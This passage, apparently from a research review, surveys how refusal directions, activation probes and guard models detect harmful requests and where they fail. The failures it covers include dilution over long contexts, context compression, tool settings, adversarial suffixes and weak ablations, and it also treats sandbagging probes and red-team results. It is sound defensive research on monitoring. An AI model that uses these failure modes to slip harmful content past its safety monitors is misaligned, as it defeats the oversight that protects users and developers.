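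A higher threshold would also make the remaining refusals easier to break. Suppose a model refuses when the harm signal exceeds 2 in chat and 5 in the tool setting, and a request has a signal of 6. An intervention that removes a fifth of the signal leaves 4.8, so the model still refuses in chat but complies in the tool setting. Rodríguez and colleagues did find that weaker ablations were enough to break refusals in the tool setting, and that adversarial suffixes broke them more often and after fewer optimisation steps.

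More than the threshold may change between the two settings. The study also identified the neurons that contributed most to the harm signal in each setting. In all seven models tested this way, disabling one setting's neurons weakened that setting's harm signal more than disabling the other setting's neurons did. The models therefore seem to compute harm in partly different ways in the two settings, even though a probe can read the result in both.

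These studies place the harmful request in the user's message. They don't test whether a direction can detect harmful content in a tool's output, which the model may treat as data rather than as a user's request.

### How length weakens a detector

A detector for long inputs has to combine information from thousands of positions into one score. Suppose a probe scores every token, and the detector flags a prompt if the mean score is above 1. If a harmful passage has 50 tokens that each score 4 and all other tokens score 0, the mean in a 100-token prompt is 200/100 = 2, so the detector flags it. In a 10,000-token prompt, the mean is 0.02, so the detector misses the same passage.

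A lower threshold for long prompts would help up to a point. If each token's score also varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, the mean over $n$ tokens varies with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$. The separation between prompts with and without the harmful passage, in standard deviations, is

$$\frac{200/n}{1/\sqrt n} = \frac{200}{\sqrt n}$$

At 10,000 tokens the separation is 2, which gives an AUROC of about 0.92, so a better threshold could still help. At a million tokens the separation is 0.2 and the AUROC is only 0.56. The mean has then lost nearly all the information, even though the probe still gives the harmful tokens high scores.

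Taking the maximum instead of the mean avoids this dilution, because the highest score stays at 4 however long the prompt is. But every harmless token is then another chance of a false alarm. If each has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of crossing the threshold, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n$$

If each token independently has a one in 10,000 chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 1% for 100 tokens and 63% for 10,000. Keeping it at 1% for 10,000 tokens would require a chance of about one in a million for each token. Real scores aren't independent, so the exact figures will differ, but longer inputs will still need a lower false positive rate per token.

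A probe at the final prompt token needs no such pooling rule, but it depends on the model carrying the evidence of harm forward to that token. In Doda's tests, this often failed even with wrapped prompts that were far shorter.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In the largest test of pooling methods, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes are not refusal directions, but long inputs pose the same problem for them.

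Training used about 3,200 examples, none with a long context. For the long-context test, the team placed attack requests before, after or between large bodies of code. The harmless long prompts combined ordinary coding questions with code in much the same way and averaged more than 900,000 tokens, so length alone could not reveal an attack. The team compared several ways of combining the token scores:

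- **Mean:** the average of a linear score over all tokens.
- **Moving average:** a running average of linear scores in which each new token counts for half, with the highest value as the result.
- **Attention:** a weighted average in which the probe learns which tokens deserve more weight.
- **MultiMax:** the highest token score from each of several learned scoring rules, added together.
- **Rolling window:** an attention-weighted average within each stretch of 10 tokens, with the highest value as the result.

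If $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ its attention weight, the rolling-window score for one scoring rule is

$$s = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

The table shows error rates in percent. The rewritten attacks are short requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro turned into stories. The last row gives the results of asking Gemini 2.5 Flash directly whether a prompt was an attack.

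| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 14.2 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| MultiMax | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 | 44.8 |
| Rolling window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
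| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 20.7 |

The mean and moving-average detectors in the first two rows use linear probes trained in the same way and differ only in how they combine the scores. Switching from the mean to the moving average reduced misses on long attacks from 99.1% to 1.7%. The activations near the attack must therefore still contain a signal that a linear probe can read, which the mean had diluted.

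The moving average also flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts. In the earlier example, a single stray token that scores 4 after a run of zeros raises this kind of average to 2, above the threshold. A window of 10 equally weighted tokens averages only 0.4 with the same stray token, but still averages 4 over a run of harmful tokens. This helps explain why the rolling window raised far fewer false alarms.

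An attention probe can also suffer from dilution. If each harmful token receives 148 times the weight of a harmless one, 50 harmful tokens hold 99% of the total weight in a prompt of 100 tokens but only 0.7% in a prompt of a million. According to one passage in the paper, attention probes raise too many false alarms on long prompts, but in the main results they raised none and missed 88% of attacks.

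Training the attention probe on long prompts solved most of the problem, but at 22 times the training cost. The rolling window achieved similar results without long training examples. Kramár and colleagues selected it for further tests and report that their findings informed the probes Google deployed in Gemini. The error rate fell further when Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the 8% of cases where the probe's output was least certain, though the uncertainty ranges were wide.

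Longer context wasn't the only change that caused errors, since the rolling-window probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks and 42% of rewritten ones. The long attacks also kept the whole request in one place. The test doesn't cover requests spread over a document so that no stretch of 10 tokens looks harmful. Kramár and colleagues used activations from only one layer and monitored only the input, not the model's answers.

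### Guard models on long texts

Dedicated guard models, which read text instead of another model's activations, have a similar problem. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 13 of them in *LongGuard*, two in both a strict and a loose setting. They embedded a short safe or unsafe passage in neutral Wikipedia text and increased the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. The table shows the percentage of unsafe passages that five of the models detected.

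| Guard model | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 13.7 | 0.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1 | 25.9 | 14.5 |
| ShieldGemma | 41.5 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| PolyGuard | 91.9 | 87.0 | 50.3 |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7 | 81.3 | 68.9 |

Recall of unsafe passages fell by an average of 50 points across all 15 settings, while accuracy on safe passages fell by only 1.3 points. The drop in recall ranged from 15 points in GPT-OSS-SafeGuard to 86 in WildGuard. Some of WildGuard's errors occurred because it failed to give a usable verdict, as it did in 40% of cases at the greatest length. NVIDIA's Nemotron Guard V2 did slightly better at 32,768 words than at 4,096, although Chen and colleagues describe the decline as steady for every model.

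Adding neutral text both lengthens the input and dilutes the unsafe passage. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues also tested inputs filled with copies of the unsafe passage. Recall fell from 85% to 68% on these inputs, and from 76% to 25% when neutral text surrounded the passage. Dilution therefore appears to cause about two-thirds of the larger drop. Length itself may matter more than this comparison suggests, because the repeated copies also give the model more evidence of harm.

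The guard models' attention showed the same dilution. In six models, the final token's attention to the unsafe passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level, while its attention to the neutral text rose. Hiding everything except the unsafe passage raised recall from 48% to 70%. Keeping the same amount of random neutral text instead lowered recall to 24%, so shortening the input does not alone explain the improvement.

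This could also affect refusal directions, because attention carries information from earlier text to a chat model's final prompt token. If the harmful passage contributes less, the projection onto the refusal direction at that token would be lower. But guard models are trained differently from chat models, and Chen and colleagues did not measure refusal directions.

Six guard models scored an average of 22 points higher across five benchmarks when the text was split into chunks of 64 to 512 words and the input was flagged if any chunk looked unsafe. The gain was smallest for models that already performed well on long texts. Like taking a maximum, chunking also gives a harmless document more chances to trigger a false alarm.

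### Compressed contexts

Some systems reduce the computation needed for long inputs by compressing text into a small number of vectors before the main model processes it. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (Nguyen and Lin, 2026) tests whether models still refuse harmful requests after compression with two methods, ICAE, which produces a fixed number of vectors, and ARC, which produces more vectors for longer texts. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused.

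| Model | Method | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, compressed | AdvBench, original | AdvBench, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | ICAE | 99.0 | 77.0 | 99.6 | 91.0 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | ICAE | 57.5 | 16.5 | 62.7 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ARC | 84.0 | 47.5 | 93.5 | 70.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | ARC | 28.5 | 23.5 | 42.9 | 31.5 |

Compression reduced refusals in every case, by 5 to 42 points. The test used short prompts and compressed each one completely, so it gives little evidence about the effect of length. In practice, a system would more often compress a long document and leave the user's question as ordinary text.

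Nguyen and Lin also examined the refusal direction for the two models with ICAE. They fitted a linear probe to predict refusals of uncompressed prompts, then applied it to compressed ones. Compression lowered the average projection of harmful prompts from clearly positive to negative, close to that of prompts the models answer. It could do this by removing information about harm, shifting all activations or encoding harm in another way.

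An attempt to restore refusals suggests that the compressed vectors still carried information about whether a prompt was harmful. Nguyen and Lin computed how these vectors changed when a prompt ended with a statement that it violated safety guidelines, then added this change to the vectors of other prompts. A small classifier decided how strongly to apply it to each vector. At the highest strength, Mistral's refusal rate on AdvBench rose from 20% to 81%, above its original 63%, while refusals of harmless prompts in their own dataset stayed near zero. The classifier could be this selective only if the vectors for harmful and harmless prompts still differed. However, Nguyen and Lin used an abliterated Llama model to write the harmful prompts in that dataset and the standard Llama 3 70B for the rest, so the classifier may have relied partly on differences in wording between the two models.

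## How can a direction be tested and improved before it is relied on?

Probes that scored over 98% on prompts from their own training datasets missed most HarmBench prompts. Researchers can find many such failures in advance by testing a direction on data that differ in known ways from the data used to find it. Several remedies improve transfer, but each addresses only some causes of failure.

### Leaving out whole datasets

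A leave-one-dataset-out test measures how well a probe works on prompts from a source absent from its training data. The official test sets that many datasets include can't measure this, because their prompts come from the same sources as the training data. Fomin's probe for Llama 3.1 8B correctly classified 99.5% of the official test prompts in Mosscap, a set of attempts to extract a password, but only 79.4% of Mosscap prompts when trained without that dataset. For another dataset, Safeguard, the two figures were 97.9% and 96.7%.

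Results can also differ completely between models, which an average over datasets and models would hide. On InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in tool outputs, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks and the Qwen3.5 2B probe caught none.

The test is too easy if the remaining datasets closely resemble the omitted one, so Fomin recommends choosing datasets that differ in attack type and formatting. The test also doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt to the probe. If all the datasets contain short text prompts, a good result gives no evidence about images or tables.

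### Harmless controls and enough of them

Matched harmless controls keep the form of a harmful request without the harm, like the cleaned prompts that caused so many false alarms. *First Token Matters* (2026) instructs a language model to rewrite requests in a similar way, for example by turning a request to teach children to use firearms into one to teach them to use tools.

A probe could still pass this kind of test by recognising the word "firearms". The pairs in *The Entanglement Wall* are harder because the two requests in each pair share a topic as well as a similar form. A thorough test needs both kinds of pair, plus harmless examples of whatever format the probe will monitor, such as stories, pictures of text or spreadsheets.

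Researchers can also delete text that reveals the answer. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* studied probes for behaviours such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The AUROC for sandbagging was 0.89 in an ordinary test but 0.51 on models trained to sandbag without mentioning it. Deletion works less well for harmful requests, because the words that reveal the answer are often the harmful content itself.

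The number of harmless examples matters most when the threshold has to be strict. If researchers set a threshold at the third-highest score of 300 harmless prompts, the nominal false-positive rate is 1%, but the true rate could be from 0.3% to 2.1% (a 90% range). With 10,000 prompts and the hundredth-highest score, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. Both ranges assume that the prompts resemble real traffic.

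Strict thresholds need a separate test because a probe can have a high AUROC and still miss many cases when few false positives are allowed. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on synthetic data and tested them on data from six other sources. The probes' average AUROC exceeded 0.91, but at a 1% false positive rate the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a monitor.

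### Does the model use the direction?

A direction meant for steering or ablation also needs a test of its effect on the model's behaviour. *Probing is not enough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, first checks that a probe beats a classifier based only on surface statistics of the text. It then tests whether adding the direction produces the behaviour (sufficiency) and whether ablating it weakens the behaviour more than ablating a random direction does (necessity).

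*A necessity check for linear safety probes*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, found that directions often pass the first of these tests and fail the second. The behaviours were refusal and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The author computed directions by difference in means and by logistic regression, and reports that all of them could steer the behaviour. Ablation gave these results:

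| Model and behaviour | Difference in means ablated | Logistic regression direction ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | behaviour fell | behaviour fell |
| Gemma 2, refusal | behaviour rose by 3 points | behaviour fell |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | behaviour fell | no effect |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | no fall | no fall in three of four versions |

The post also says that every direction detected its behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, but its own results show an AUROC of 0.49 for the difference-in-means direction in Mistral.

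The author's explanation is that a difference in means can pick up a feature, such as formality or length, that varies widely among prompts of the same class and also differs somewhat between the classes. The proposed correction finds the axis $u$ along which prompts of the same class vary most, and removes it from the direction $r$:

$$r_c = r - u\,u^\top r, \qquad \cos(r, r_c) = \sqrt{1 - \cos^2(r, u)}$$

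A low cosine between the plain and corrected directions means much of the plain direction lay along $u$. In Gemma 2 the cosine was 0.54, so 71% of the plain direction's squared length lay along $u$. Ablating the corrected direction lowered refusals by 17 points. For refusal in Llama 3 the cosine was at least 0.92, and the correction slightly weakened the effect of ablation.

The full check has three steps:

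1. Compute both directions and their cosine.
2. Keep the plain direction if the cosine is at least 0.80, and otherwise use the corrected one.
3. Ablate the chosen direction at every token, and reject it unless the behaviour clearly falls (the 95% confidence interval for the change must exclude zero).

Across 22 cases, the check found a working direction in all 17 where one existed and rejected the other five. But the author chose the cosine threshold of 0.80 using the same cases. Since no cosine fell between 0.55 and 0.92, any threshold in that gap would have given the same result. The author is least confident that the threshold will suit behaviours other than refusal and sycophancy. A failed ablation is hard to interpret, because later layers may rebuild the signal.

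The correction misses the strongest shortcuts. In the toy model with blunt harmful prompts and polite harmless ones, bluntness hardly varies within either class, so the correction would leave it in the direction. Ablating this contaminated direction also stops refusals of blunt prompts, so the direction would pass that test. Researchers would discover the problem only by repeating the ablation on polite harmful prompts.

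### Asking the model to classify the input

When asked whether a prompt is harmful, a model can often answer correctly even if a probe on the same model gets it wrong. Prompted probing uses this ability by adding a question or instruction to the input and applying the probe to the activations that follow it.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, tested the method on GPT-4o. They asked the model a question about a passage, such as whether it contained harassment, and trained a "prompted probe" on the last token of the prompt. Prompted probes improved most on ordinary probes when there were few training examples. The paper also tested how well probes transferred from English to other languages and between single messages and longer conversations. In all four comparisons, prompted probes transferred at least as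 well as ordinary ones. Placing the question only after the passage worked almost as well as placing it before and after.

David and Fomin (October 2026) tested which part of the instruction produces the benefit. They wrote a series of short suffixes, each with one more element than the last, and added them after the user's text in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B. Nine of their 13 benchmarks contained harmful requests or attacks. They left out each benchmark in turn and ranked its malicious prompts against a shared pool of harmless ones. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in points out of 100, compared with no suffix.

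| Suffix | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Make a decision about the message | +2.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Classify it by grammar | +2.0 | +0.9 | +2.3 |
| Classify it by length | −1.6 | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Classify it as A or B, with no meaning given | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

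In Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels helped about as much as the real ones. David and Fomin conclude that classifying improves the ranking and that the named criterion hardly matters. However, the suffix for classifying by length lowered the AUROC in Llama, which doesn't fit this conclusion.

The criterion did matter at a strict threshold. These are the average percentages of malicious prompts caught at 1% false positives:

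| Suffix | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 30.2 | 17.8 |
| A or B | 22.5 | 34.4 | 35.3 |
| Malicious or benign | 50.5 | 34.7 | 42.0 |

In Llama, the meaningless labels improved AUROC but made a strict detector worse. Naming the real classes raised Gemma's recall from 21.0% to 83.7% on AdvBench, but only from 2.2% to 3.8% on Mosscap.

The suffixes also helped probes that pool scores over many tokens, improving 110 of 120 combinations of probe and suffix. But for these probes, classification may not be the main reason for the improvement. Averaged over all 24 combinations of model, layer and pooling method, the unrelated fact raised the AUROC by 0.9 points, compared with 1.3 for the malicious-or-benign instruction.

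### Transfer of a difference in means on Gemma

One of David and Fomin's experiments applies directly to refusal directions because it used a difference in means instead of a trained probe. They computed the direction from every source of attacks except one, then tested it on the source left out. In Gemma, the AUROC was 0.74 without a suffix and about 0.93 with one. The directions from different sources were nearly perpendicular without a suffix, with an average cosine of 0.18, compared with 0.90 when a classification suffix was added.

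In terms of the causes of failure, the suffix replaced several different encodings with a common one. But any suffix raised the AUROC to about 0.93, so reading the activation at a later, fixed piece of text may be enough. Llama and Qwen had little to gain because they started at 0.93 and 0.96. David and Fomin use this to explain why trained probes improved less in those two models, but this doesn't hold for Llama, whose trained probe improved more than Gemma's.

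David and Fomin do not claim that the probe measures true harmfulness. The A and B labels worked, which shows that the suffix need not contain words about attacks, but not what the probe has learned about the user's text. Asking for a classification might make many properties of a prompt easier to detect, including style and source, and the training labels would still determine which of them the probe uses. They suggest applying the same suffixes to an unrelated property, such as the type of task, to find out whether the effect is specific to harm.

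The suffix adds little computation. The software processes its 29 tokens after the user's text, records the activation and then discards the suffix, so the model's answer doesn't change. An ordinary probe needs no extra tokens, but a separate monitoring model has to process the whole conversation again.

### Rewriting the training prompts

Prompted probing doesn't change the training data, so a probe can still learn a shortcut from them. Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) changed the data in *Refusal Before Decoding*. They paired requests that a model should refuse with requests it should answer, and had another language model rewrite each request in the style of its partner. After filtering, they had 4,982 requests to refuse and 5,000 to answer.

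Adding rewritten copies of the prompts to balance style across the two classes should work because a style that is equally common in both drops out of the difference in means. Even if all the harmful prompts are blunt and all the harmless ones polite, adding a copy of each prompt in the opposite style makes half of each class blunt. Rewriting can fail if the language model doing it softens a harmful request until it is no longer harmful. It also balances only the styles already in the data, so it wouldn't prepare a probe for role-play if none of the prompts used it.

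Collu and colleagues then divided the data by topic: they grouped prompts with similar meanings and assigned each group to the training, validation or test set. A random division could put a request in the training set and its rewritten copy in the test set, letting the probe succeed by recognising the topic. Splitting by topic complements a leave-one-dataset-out test, which removes a source's style from training but may leave the same topics in other datasets.

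The best evidence that balanced data help comes from Smith and colleagues' harm probe, which they trained on dangerous text in both harmful and innocent tasks. By contrast, Fomin had little success with standard methods for removing shortcuts after collecting unbalanced data.

Examples from the intended use often help more than additional general data. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probe noticeably with 32 labelled examples from the new source, half of them high-stakes. With more examples, the probe outperformed Llama 3.3 70B prompted to do the same task. Keeping the synthetic training data still helped when they had 256 new examples.

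### Combining a probe with a stronger classifier

A probe with too many false alarms can still be useful in a cascade, where it only selects inputs for a second classifier to check. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.95 and its scores for harmful and harmless inputs follow bell curves of equal width. With a threshold that flags 1% of harmless inputs, it catches 50% of harmful ones. Loosening the threshold to flag 5.5% of harmless inputs raises that to 77%, but the second classifier then has to dismiss most of the false alarms.

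McKenzie and colleagues built a cascade that sent the cases closest to the probe's median score to a language model and averaged the two scores. Cascades usually did as well as the language model alone with a half to a third of the compute. But half of the test examples were high-stakes, which put the uncertain cases near the median. In real traffic, where harmful requests are rare, the median input is harmless, so a cascade should send the highest-scoring inputs to the language model instead.

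Anthropic's system works this way. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a linear probe that uses activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and monitors every conversation as the model writes. It looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If its score exceeds a threshold, a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

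$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a large classifier on every exchange. A cascade without a probe flagged 0.036% but used eight times as much compute as the system with the probe.

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on some 198,000 attempts to break the system and found one serious vulnerability, or 0.005 per thousand attempts. The earlier systems had rates of 0.009 to 0.019. A single event is too few to establish an improvement, because the 95% confidence interval extends to 0.028, which is above the earlier rates.

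Combining the probe and the classifier helped because they tended to make different mistakes. Anthropic also argues in its summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, that attackers find it harder to manipulate a model's activations than its answers. McKenzie and colleagues are more cautious, noting that targeted attacks can defeat linear probes, although the attackers often need access to the model's internals.

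A cascade can't recover a harmful input that the probe scores too low to escalate, so it compensates for false alarms much better than for misses. If an input format lowered all the probe's scores, fewer harmful inputs would reach the second classifier.

### Which remedies match which causes

Retraining the model is another option. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains a model to produce the same activations for a disguised prompt as for the plain one, at the final tokens they share. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026), consistency training helped a refusal probe fitted before the training keep working when attackers split the same text into unusual tokens. This approach requires examples of the format change and access to the model's weights.

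The table matches these remedies, and those from earlier experiments, to the four causes.

| Cause | Sign in testing | Remedies with supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut feature | matched harmless controls score high | balanced or rewritten training data; CARE, in Gemma |
| Baseline shift | AUROC holds up but the old threshold fails | a new threshold; subtracting the average activation of the new kind of input |
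| Different encoding | a refitted probe works and the old one does not | labelled examples of the new kind; a suffix, in Gemma; consistency training |
| Missing signal | refitted probes fail at every layer and position | none that works from the prompt's activations alone |

A baseline shift is the easiest problem to fix, because resetting a threshold requires only harmless examples of the new kind. Correcting for a different encoding usually requires harmful examples too, which are scarce for new formats. For dilution in long inputs, better pooling works well if the harmful passage is in one place.

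A signal missing from the prompt may appear when the model writes its answer, so monitoring the answer can catch some of these cases. Prompted probing might help if the model could recognise the harm but doesn't do so until asked. It can't help if the model doesn't understand the content at all.

Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from written chat prompts. Subtracting an average has worked for steering on images, but the published tests don't cover harm detectors for speech or tables. David and Fomin say any benefit for tables, code, tool calls or multi-turn conversations is conjecture.
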